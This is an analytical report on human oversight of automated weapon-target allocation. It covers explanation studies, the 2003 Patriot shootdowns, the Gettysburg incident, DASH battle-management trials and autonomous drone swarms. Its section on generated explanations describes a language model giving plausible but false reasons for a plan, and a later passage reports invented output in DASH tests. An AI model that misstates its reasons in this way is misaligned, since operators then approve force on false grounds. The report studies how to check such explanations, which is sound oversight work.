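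Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested how well people understood what drones were doing and detected errors. The displays explained why a drone had changed its behaviour, for example by flying lower because of mist. Seventy-eight online workers each watched one of five videos, each about 90 seconds long, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In some videos, a drone reported mist or a person that wasn't there.

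When two drones reported events at the same time, 64 per cent of the online workers understood both events with brief explanations, and 48 per cent with detailed ones. With only about 16 people per video, that is a difference of two or three people. Participants often said that things happened too fast. With one event, more than 80 per cent looked at the drone's video or wanted to, but with two, only about 20 per cent reported looking at both drones' videos.

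In an experiment by Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, participants answered 62.5 per cent of questions about the mission correctly when a single drone was right, and 23 per cent when it was wrong. Five of the seven experienced participants accepted a false detection of a person. The researchers concluded that explanations made automation bias worse, but the experiment cannot show this because nobody watched the same videos without explanations. The video with the false detection also drew most of the complaints that objects were hard to recognise, so participants might have done equally badly without explanations.

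The test by Schneider and colleagues came closest to the job of approving an allocation. Twenty-two people checked six plans that assigned seven tasks to four rescue robots. Two plans used correct data, and the other four each used data with five planted errors, such as a wrong speed or a missing piece of equipment. Half the participants received explanations that showed some of the underlying data. The others received tables comparing two plans, like those Zehtabi and colleagues designed.

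Before seeing any explanation, the two groups judged 77 and 70 per cent of the plans correctly. Someone who called every plan wrong would have scored 67 per cent. Participants who saw the underlying data fixed 63 per cent of the planted errors, against 30 per cent in the other group, and made far fewer unnecessary changes. But when asked afterwards whether the data were now correct, they were right only 18 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent in the other group. Nobody in the group with tables had removed all the errors from a faulty plan, so most of them must have declared a plan sound when it still had errors. The explanations helped people fix particular errors but did not help them recognise when errors remained. Because both groups received explanations, the test does not show how well people would have done without any.

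### Whether explanations make bad plans more acceptable

The main objection to explanations is that they make people more willing to accept a plan whether it is good or bad. A measure of overall accuracy can hide this when bad plans are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plans are bad and that an explanation has the following invented effect:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
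| Good plans accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Bad plans accepted | 40% | 70% |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 790 | 918 |
| Bad plans approved | 20 | 35 |

The operator makes many more correct decisions but also approves almost twice as many bad plans. The explanation has made the operator more lenient without improving their ability to tell good plans from bad (d′ stays at about 1.1).

The tests of what users liked are consistent with the objection but do not establish it, because they did not compare good plans with bad ones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment also lacks the comparison needed to establish it. The false confidence in the test by Schneider and colleagues is more troubling, because participants misjudged the result even after working through the explanations.

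In the IMPACT experiments, however, the planner's reasons helped participants reject bad plans. Participants could compare those reasons with facts the planner lacked, just as the people who repaired the rescue plans could compare the displayed speeds and equipment with what they knew about the robots. The results suggest that an explanation helps when it includes something the operator can check independently, and that merely restating the planner's conclusion in more detail encourages agreement without helping the operator judge the plan.

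One remedy is to show a close alternative, and the convoy experiments described earlier give this some support. In the radar example, the alternative would be the plan that scores 11.9, with a note that it swaps B and C. Another remedy is to show uncertainty, which may have contributed to the results with the fullest IMPACT display. A display can also list factors missing from the formula, with a note such as "people near the route are not included in this score". None of the tests above isolated the effect of such a list, and operators may stop reading one that never changes.

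Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend keeping explanations brief, prioritizing events that threaten the mission, and making the evidence easy to check, for example by showing the relevant video frames beside the text. They also tried showing a detailed explanation only when the drone's confidence was low. This reduces clutter, but errors made with high confidence then receive the least scrutiny. In one of their videos, a drone falsely reported mist with high confidence, so viewers saw only the brief explanation.

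### Computed reasons and plausible text

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the plan. The systems of Čyras and Schneider and their colleagues fill sentence templates with values from the calculation. The sentences are stiff, and the values may rest on bad data, but software can trace each value to its source.

A language model can write more naturally and answer questions nobody anticipated, but if it sees only the finished plan and a description of the drones, it has to guess the reasons. In the example, B is going to the mortar because C is almost as good as B against the truck, with a 0.8 chance instead of 0.9, but only half as good against the mortar. The model might write instead that B is going to the mortar because the truck is less valuable. The truck is worth less, but that isn't the reason, because the best plan stays the same even if the truck's value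 rises from 3 to 8, which is more than the mortar's 6.

This suggests a test for generated explanations. The software changes the fact stated as the reason, solves the problem again and checks whether the plan changes. If it doesn't, the stated fact did not determine the plan by itself. The test needs a fast planner, and it can miss cases in which several facts would each have been sufficient.

It is safer to use the language model only to translate the operator's question into a constraint for the solver and to put the solver's answer into words. A separate program can then check that every drone, target and number in the text matches the solver's output. The program would have more trouble detecting a false causal link between two true statements, and it cannot tell whether the model translated the question correctly. The operator should therefore also see the constraint, for example "C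 must attack the radar", before relying on the answer.

Tests of bare, uninformative explanations provide little evidence about this danger. Participants were not much persuaded by an apology or by a statement that the others would refuse, but a fluent explanation with specific, invented reasons could be far more convincing. None of these user tests included such an explanation.

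## The record of air and missile defence

Long before drone swarms existed, air defence crews worked with computers that recommended which weapon should engage which target. When armies relied on guns, every gun in range could fire at an approaching aircraft, so nobody had to match weapons to targets, but missiles were too expensive to use this way. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe how American commanders came to want the most suitable unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each threat. By the end of the 1970s, the Missile Minder system was recommending a unit for each threat, and operators could let it issue the orders automatically. The Patriot system, which the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, built part of this logic into the weapon.

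### From radar track to launch

In outline, an air defence system goes through six steps:

1. The radar detects an object several times, and the computer joins the detections into a track with a position, speed and heading.
2. The computer classifies the track by comparing its flight profile with stored criteria. The system also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.
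3. The computer ranks the threats, partly by where they will land. In 2003, Patriot crews left six Iraqi missiles alone because of their predicted impact area, a US military spokesperson told Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.
4. The computer pairs each threat with a launcher and an interceptor. This is the weapon-target problem described earlier, although a single battery may simply use the first launcher available.
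5. It works out the earliest and latest useful launch times.
6. It waits for an operator's consent, or fires unless someone stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two modes for the last step of an engagement. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort the missile in flight.

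Hawley's main criticism of Patriot's automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence a decision. Its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and the computer is much more likely to misidentify an object.

The crew must decide in the time left by the earlier steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a radar detects a missile 100 km away, closing at 1.5 km per second, and that the battery must hit it at least 10 km away. The missile reaches the 10 km point in 60 seconds. An interceptor that averages 1 km per second takes 10 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch it within 50 seconds of detection. If tracking and classification take 10 seconds, the crew has 40 seconds to decide.

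A battery must launch much earlier to leave time for a second shot if the first interceptor misses. If it takes 5 seconds to see the result, the first interceptor has to leave at 12.5 seconds, and the crew has 2.5 seconds to decide. Firing two interceptors at once restores the crew's 40 seconds but may waste a missile.

Attacks on ground targets usually leave more time to reconsider. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes almost seven minutes to reach a truck 10 km away, and the operator can call off the attack for most of that time if the radio link holds.

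### The Tornado and the F/A-18

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. None of the missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected caused damage or deaths. The two aircraft were a British Tornado, whose crew of two died, and a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

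The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They received no reply to their IFF query and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry's findings that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, and that a Tornado descending towards its airfield met those criteria. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without IFF.

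The Patriot crew had few independent ways to check the symbol. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The battery could query the Tornado's encrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

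The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Accounts differ on how long this crew had to decide. The British inquiry gives about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its soldiers, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, on an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the Tornado's destruction at three minutes. These figures may cover different intervals, but a crew with a minute could have asked the neighbouring battery what it saw, while a crew with ten seconds could have done little more than read the symbol.

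The American investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent (U.S. Department of War, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

The second shootdown happened on 2 April, after commanders had tried to add a safeguard. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. Two F/A-18s were near Karbala, flying back to their aircraft carrier, when the error began. There are two accounts of what followed.

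The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official summary. One battery mistook the Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be fired.

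In Hawley's account, the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18.

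If the official summary is right, people approved an attack on a target they had misidentified, but if Hawley is right, the decisive order was not meant to approve an engagement. The standby rule had put a person back into the process, but it also meant that a routine order about launchers gave permission to fire.

The accounts of blame also conflict. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile, a recommendation he considered hindsight bias. The Post quotes a military spokeswoman saying no disciplinary action was warranted. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but that the official summary gave no details.

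After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that getting permission to fire often takes too long against ballistic missiles. No more missiles came, so the war did not test the new rule.

### Crews who learned not to question the system

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how the shootdowns had become almost inevitable. He worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation" and their failure to take in what their displays showed.

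Hawley traced the problem to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but developers did not fully fix this, and the warnings did not reach the training courses. Success in the 1991 Gulf War then encouraged crews to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Training emphasised set procedures, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

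Other inquiries support much of this. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air. The Defense Science Board found that operators had learned to trust software that suited heavy missile attacks but not skies crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

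Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he had a stake in this explanation. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how the military buys and develops software. Its cases include the Patriot shootdowns and the US warship Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. The two explanations are compatible, since better software might have classified the Tornado correctly and a better-trained crew might have questioned the symbol.

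A later test suggests that the problem went beyond two unlucky crews. In 2006, the Army tested software meant to correct many of the faults found in Iraq, along with a new coordination centre that gave commanders a fuller picture. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents, and conditions likely to cause them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test shows that a software upgrade alone was not enough, though it probably understates what well-prepared crews could have done with the new software, because these crews had not met their training objectives.

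The accident reports do not show how often crews correctly rejected false threats, because they count the two aircraft that crews shot down but not the friendly aircraft that the computer misclassified and crews left alone. If crews had let 18 such aircraft go, they would have rejected 90 per cent of the false threats, but the record would contain the same eleven engagements as if they had let none go and the rate were zero. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, which suggest that at least some errors did not end in a shootdown, but he gives no count.

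Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were of friendly aircraft, which alarmed the Army. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one in every 20,500. Both figures are correct, and together they show why a crew should be suspicious of missile warnings when friendly traffic is heavy. There were nearly 4,600 sorties for each missile that Patriot engaged, so if the computer had mistaken just one sortie in 4,600 for a missile, about half of its missile warnings would have been false.

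### The wrong target, correctly paired

Neither shootdown was mainly an allocation error. If the Tornado had been an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, firing a Patriot at it would have been sensible. A perfect planner would have made the same choice with the same data.

| Step | Possible error | In the 2003 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The computer or crew mistakes one kind of object for another | Tornado; F/A-18 in the official account |
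| Ranking | A dangerous missile gets a low priority | Not a cause of either shootdown |
| Pairing | Two launchers fire at one missile while another gets through | Not a cause of either shootdown |
| Release | A weapon fires when nobody meant it to | F/A-18 in Hawley's account, after a false track |

Errors of ranking and pairing may also be harder to find afterwards, because an interceptor wasted on a harmless missile may go unnoticed, whereas the destruction of a friendly jet leads to an inquiry. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army's history does not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several Iraqi missiles. Some of those decisions may have been sound, like the six based on predicted impact. The scarcity of well-known pairing errors is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

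Identification is still a problem more than twenty years later. Late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, who had attacked the strike group earlier that night.

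The Gettysburg uses Aegis, the US Navy's computerised system for tracking threats and controlling weapons. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes failures in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and in Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions. The people on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the missile launches, because its helicopter was landing.

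Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and that the two jets carried the label "unknown" instead of "friendly". After an airman radioed "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire.

The Navy's investigators held the commanding officer responsible for the decision to fire, whereas the American investigators in the Tornado case found no negligence. But the Navy's investigators also found that the officer's team could not help him regain an accurate understanding of the situation. A commander's decision on each launch is a weak safeguard when the commander, the crew and the computer all depend on the same faulty information.

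### Approving a pairing, a batch or a mode

A single approval can cover very different amounts of force:

| What the person approves | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One pairing | Patriot in semi-automatic mode | One engagement, which the crew can still abort |
| A batch | A plan that contains ten pairings | All ten go ahead unless someone removes one |
| A mode | Patriot in automatic mode with launchers ready | Any later track that meets the criteria draws fire |

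An Aegis crew can write rules in advance, known as doctrine statements, that set which tracks the system treats as threats and how it responds. In the most automatic setting, Aegis can fire at tracks that meet the rules without a new human decision for each one. The important human judgement is made earlier, when someone writes the rule and switches it on. That judgement may be wrong two hours later if friendly jets begin to return along a path that the rule treats as threatening.

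Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, relies heavily on the third step in the sequence. It predicts where each rocket will land and saves interceptors for those that threaten populated or protected areas. When crew members approve an interception, they are judging a rocket that the software has already selected, and they may pay little attention to those it has ruled out. If the software wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in a field, the crew may never be asked to approve an interception.

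The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System connects radars and launchers that used to work in separate batteries, so a launcher can fire using data from a distant radar. In 2007, Hawley listed an integrated system of this kind among promising developments. Such a system could have given the isolated crew in Kuwait a better picture of the airspace.

Connecting batteries also makes allocation harder. If three batteries have four launchers each, a battery working alone chooses among four launchers for a given threat, while a connected force may choose among all twelve. A person can still understand one such choice, but cannot easily see how it affects the response to every other threat. Shared data can also spread errors. In the official account of the F/A-18 shootdown, two batteries and a command centre became more certain because they agreed with one another. A shared network needs to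 show whether two reports come from independent sensors or repeat the same mistake.

### When a raid is too large for individual approvals

The best argument for automatic pairing is that people can die while an operator is deciding. Suppose ten missiles like the one in the timing example arrive together. The crew has 40 seconds and needs 8 to approve each pairing, so it can approve five. If the battery has enough interceptors and each has a 0.8 chance of success, an average of one of the five engaged missiles gets through, along with the five that are not engaged, for a total of six. In automatic mode the battery engages all ten, and an average of two get through.

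Drones are slower than missiles but can come in greater numbers. Fifty drones flying at 50 metres per second take 200 seconds to cover 10 km, which leaves the operator four seconds to decide on each. Approving engagements in batches would help, but then the operator has to trust that every track in a batch is hostile.

Hawley accepts this argument. He thinks saturation attacks clearly require a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust the system too little can also cause harm by holding it back. The Defense Science Board also thought that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic protocol. But it objected to using one in a war with nine missile engagements in 30 days and aircraft constantly passing overhead.

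Patriot's success against those nine missiles shows that a highly automated defence can save lives. There were no large raids, so it is poor evidence about them, and it doesn't show how many missiles a crew would have stopped by approving each launch. Hawley argues, however, that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to control each step directly.

A compromise that let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles but required consent for anything that might be an aircraft would have failed in 2003, because the computer had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. A safer rule would use information that does not depend on the classification, such as whether friendly aircraft are due to land nearby. Commanders could clear a corridor of friendly traffic before switching to automatic mode, and switch back when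 the raid ends. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this reason.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force began testing software that recommends actions for a whole battle rather than against one incoming missile. The tests are a series of events called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). According to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*, serving personnel and companies spent two weeks in Las Vegas building prototypes at the first event, in April.

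The second sprint compared software with human-only teams. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human teams. According to the Air Force's own copy of the article, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

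At five seconds each, one person would need over eight hours to look through the six thousand solutions produced in an hour, so the software has to choose which few to show. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported a more cautious official assessment than the press release gave. Its headline refers to invented output, a problem that generating more options does not solve.

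In the third sprint, in September 2025, software and people drew up courses of action, which are plans for what the available forces should do. The software took account of risk, fuel, time limits, the mix of forces and their routes. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these results:

| | Time to produce options | Options judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
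| Best software | Under one minute | 97% |
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |

The Air Force also says the recommendations were up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods. A cut from 19 minutes to under one is about 95 per cent, so the two figures probably come from different tools or tasks.

The comparison favours the software in other ways. It sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that the scenario involved several services and was not typical of Air Force training, so people may have done badly partly because the problem was unfamiliar. The Air Force, which ran the programme, also judged the answers. Judgements from an independent panel that did not know which options came from software would be more convincing.

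Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is too large to dismiss. If the same rates occurred in practice, an operator who picked one of the best tool's options at random would get an invalid plan 3% of the time, compared with 52% for people who made their own plans.

A viable plan is not necessarily the best one, and a tactically valid plan can still rest on a misidentified target. The Tornado engagement, for example, followed the crew's procedures and the rules in force. The DASH figures measure how well software and people produce options, but an approving officer has to recognise the 3 invalid options among 100. People whose own plans failed half the time might find that difficult, although some faults are easier to spot than to avoid. Planting faults in the software's plans, as described earlier, would show whether they can spot them.

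## Drone swarms in trials and in combat

In the DASH sprints, the Air Force at least counted how many plans were valid. Public accounts of armed drone swarms seldom include such a count, because most come from companies that sell the software or ministries that buy it. They do give some idea of the operator's role. The questions for each system are who chose the targets, who matched drones to them, what the operator saw before approving, and whether the match could change afterwards.

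### Auterion's demonstrations

The clearest answers come from Auterion's demonstration on a Maryland farm in August 2026. The operator marked five patches on a camera image of a tank, one for each drone, and released all the drones with one button. RTVI reports that the quadcopters lined up in a V about 200 metres from the tank and then crashed into its side one after another. The drones carried chalk instead of explosives.

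The operator chose the target, matched the drones to the patches and saw the real object. The case was also easy, because all 120 ways to match five drones with five patches end in five hits on the same tank, so a poor match would have made little difference. With five different vehicles instead of five patches, some of the 120 matches would waste the heaviest warhead on a truck.

Marking by hand also takes time. If each mark took three seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, the operator would need 15 seconds for five drones and two and a half minutes for fifty. Once released, drones flying at 20 metres per second would cover 200 metres in ten seconds, leaving little time to reconsider. RTVI does not say whether the operator could still have redirected a drone.

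Auterion seems to have left more to Nemyx, its swarming software, in its other trials. In *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, an article for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan describes an exercise in Hawaii in November 2025 in which at least 20 drones flew as a swarm. An operator picked out four vehicles with a feature called Pixel Lock, and the drones then attacked on their own. Rozouvan does not explain who decided which drone attacked which vehicle.

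In January 2026, one operator at a military range in Florida commanded three drones with live anti-armour warheads against three targets. Auterion (2026) says the operator assigned objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation, deconfliction and the final approach. Assigning "objectives" could mean giving each drone a target, or giving the group three targets to divide. The Pentagon video described earlier, in which the operator only selects a target, fits the second reading better. Three drones and three targets can be matched in only six ways, so an operator could quickly check the software's choice. An operator could not do so with the hundreds of drones that Lorenz Meier, Auterion's head, told Janes the software could support.

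Auterion's descriptions also differ on who chooses the targets. When Auterion (2025) launched Nemyx, Meier said it "rapidly identifies, prioritizes, and neutralizes multiple threats", which describes the software as helping to choose targets. In the Maryland and Hawaii events, a person picked them. Both descriptions can be true of a product with several modes, so a buyer has to ask which mode a given demonstration used.

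Another demonstration in Munich, in December 2025, combined eight small attack drones and two fixed-wing surveillance drones from three manufacturers. Matching drones to tasks matters more in a mixed fleet because one drone cannot simply replace another. In a statement from Auterion, Meier said that the battlefield was moving towards unmanned formations "with humans in command". That phrase could describe either an operator who marks every target or one who gives a single order and watches.

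### Small groups in combat in Ukraine

According to RTVI, Meier claims that drones with Auterion's technology have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine and that newer models have used automatic target recognition in hundreds of strikes. RTVI cites no independent confirmation. If the hundreds are part of the 6,000, recognition software contributed to at most one strike in six. In the rest, a person presumably picked the target and the drone steered itself for the last stretch. The figures don't include how many drones worked together, so they aren't evidence of swarming.

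The total also leaves out attacks that did not happen. By January 2026, Auterion had shipped more than 30,000 strike kits to Ukraine, so no more than about one kit in five can have produced an autonomous strike. The others may have been in storage, flown by hand, jammed or shot down, and in some cases an operator may have called off the attack. Auterion gives no figure for attacks that operators called off, which matter most for judging oversight.

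The best-documented case of drones dividing work in combat is the small group built by Swarmer, made up of a scout and two bombers. The Wall Street Journal reported on such swarms on 2 September 2025. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers engage it automatically. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when.

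When two bombers attack one target, the timing can matter a good deal, though the order hardly does. Whether to attack now is one of the three decisions behind a strike, and here the drones make part of it. If the second bomber arrives 90 seconds after the first, someone may have driven up in the meantime to help the wounded. The operator's main safeguard would then be to keep watching through the scout and be able to stop the second bomber.

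Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, keeps the human decision closer to the strike. According to The Straits Times, its drones plan their own route to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they are told to hit targets the operator has identified. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud told the paper that this had worked very well against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones.

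This is the account of one satisfied user, but his explanation is plausible. A drone that starts 5 km away and flies at 20 metres per second needs more than four minutes to arrive, while one circling 500 metres away needs 25 seconds. The time is saved by having the drones in place beforehand, and the operator can use some of it to look at the target. It is less clear who picks the drone for each target. That choice becomes an allocation problem when a dozen drones are circling with different amounts of battery left.

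Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones, but the group reported in combat had three. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times says only that swarms may have played a role, and the number of drones does not show that they were used, because each drone could have had its own pilot. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because the radio networks that link the drones are difficult to scale up.

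### Orders to a whole group

In these Ukrainian systems, the operator still points at something on a screen. The American research agency DARPA explored more general orders in its OFFSET programme, which aimed at swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for fighting in cities. In the field experiments behind *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, discussed at the start, an operator turned the commander's plan into swarm tactics. An order to surround a building does not specify which drones should go. If software picks them, an operator who dislikes the choice has to either withdraw the order or name the drones by hand, which brings back the work that the tactic was meant to avoid.

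TechSpot described a test in California by the start-up Scout AI. Someone entered a command phrase, and a large AI model planned the mission and divided it among smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. Each smaller model then issued its own commands to the machine it ran on. The system found its target and destroyed it with an explosive drone.

The meaning of the order could change when the large model turned the phrase into tasks, and again when the smaller models turned those tasks into movements. In the chemical-plant study by Chen and colleagues, language models that planned everything themselves often assigned steps to the wrong robots. One successful strike is too little evidence to estimate how often that would happen in this system.

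The Pentagon wants to use this way of giving orders across the whole force. Its prize challenge for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is meant to replace the practice of assigning at least one trained operator to each drone. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the intended user as a single ordinary service member.

The public requirements are fairly specific about tasking. According to DIU, the software must accept voice, text and haptic input. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* reports that Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Pentagon office for autonomous warfare when the challenge opened, did not want commanders "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". A menu selection is unambiguous, but software can misinterpret a spoken order, so it needs to show its interpretation before the drones move.

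NextGen Defense also reports a requirement that swarms stay within clearly defined constraints set by the operator. This could be the most useful requirement for oversight, because an order to stay west of a river applies to every later plan, while approval of a particular pairing no longer applies once the drones swap tasks. But the software has to be able to test the constraint. It can check the drones' positions against a map, but to follow an order not to attack anyone who is surrendering, it would have to recognise surrender from the air.

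The requirements cover approval in less detail. Jamison (2026) writes in *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator* that the software should turn intent into action "while preserving human oversight". According to Newsroom America, the department said in November that its evaluation had focused on technologies that let operators "task, manage and understand" the vehicles, but the announcement does not mention approving or rejecting a plan.

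The workload criterion mentioned earlier could even discourage checking. Software can reduce the operator's workload by presenting plans more clearly or by asking for fewer approvals, and a workload score doesn't distinguish between the two. Testers could do so by planting faults and seeing whether operators catch them. The testing rounds would be a good time for this, because ExecutiveGov reports that the most successful companies go straight on to contracts for large-scale fielding.

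Swarm Forge, a second Pentagon programme, brings companies and serving troops together for field trials called Crucibles. Before the June trial in Florida, Jamison (2026) reported in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* that 133 companies or teams had applied and that some of the 25 selected would only observe. The organisers said they aimed to advance autonomous systems while maintaining human oversight.

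Most of what has been published since is similar to Lockheed Martin's statement that its swarm software successfully delivered "both offensive and defensive capabilities" at the June event. RTVI mentions a further round for Auterion in September. Neither programme seems to have released figures on how often operators changed or refused the software's proposals, and the department has not said whether the orchestrator results it has promised will include such figures.

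### A drone that ranked its own targets

The Swedish test mentioned at the start involved only one drone, but it is relevant because nobody had to choose or confirm a target once the mission had begun. The drone, from BAE Systems Bofors's ALMA programme, was a loitering munition, a weapon that searches an area before it attacks. The Swedish firm Scaleout supplied the software.

The Tom's Hardware article *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a drone that detected and located several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. A person pressed a button to start the system, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe.

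People had set the mission's parameters for engaging an armoured engineering vehicle and had drawn the map. They chose the kind of target, and the drone chose the specific object, so the headline of Amir's article, that the drone picked its own target, is only partly right. If the area contains only one such vehicle and the recognition software is right, choosing the kind of target also determines the object. It does not if there are five such vehicles, or if the software mistakes a civilian bulldozer for a military one.

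Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how a ranking of this sort works, in an account of an arctic strike demonstration that Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. A camera and a small onboard computer detect objects and estimate where they are. A weighted formula then scores every object, and the drone pursues the one with the highest score. With invented weights of 0.5 for the type of vehicle, 0.3 for the software's confidence and 0.2 for the number of sightings, all on a scale from 0 to 1, the calculation might look like this:

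| Object | Type | Confidence | Sightings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command vehicle | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Radar vehicle, first seen | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Radar vehicle, after more sightings | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.86 |

The drone would first head for the command vehicle and then turn towards the radar. Scaleout presents this as a strength because the system can react to a more important target without the operator. The person who set the weights had decided that radars matter more than command vehicles, but had not decided to attack this particular radar or command vehicle.

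If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the attack once it detects the target again with enough confidence. Scaleout reports that its position estimates came within 1 to 2 metres of the true position, which helps if the vehicle has not moved. If the vehicle has driven off and a similar one has parked nearby, the drone might attack the wrong one. That risk is an inference from the design, and Scaleout reports no such case.

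Nobody confirmed the target in the ALMA mission, although there was time to do so. Reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, which left up to two minutes for the flight to the target and the attack. That is far longer than a Patriot crew may have, and long enough for a person to look at a picture and answer yes or no. The obstacle would be the radio link, because the drone is meant to work under enemy jamming. Jamming would also cut off the standby pilot, so this failsafe is weakest in the conditions the drone was built for.

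No human made the choice, partly because of how the drone was configured. Scaleout says that reconnaissance can run without triggering an approach and that users can set the level of autonomy for each mission. An army could have the same drone stop after ranking and wait for a human's answer whenever the link works.

### Missing counts of refusals and errors

| System | Who chose the target | Who matched drones to targets | What the operator saw first | Change after approval |
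|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auterion, Maryland (demonstration) | Operator | Operator | The tank, on camera | Unclear |
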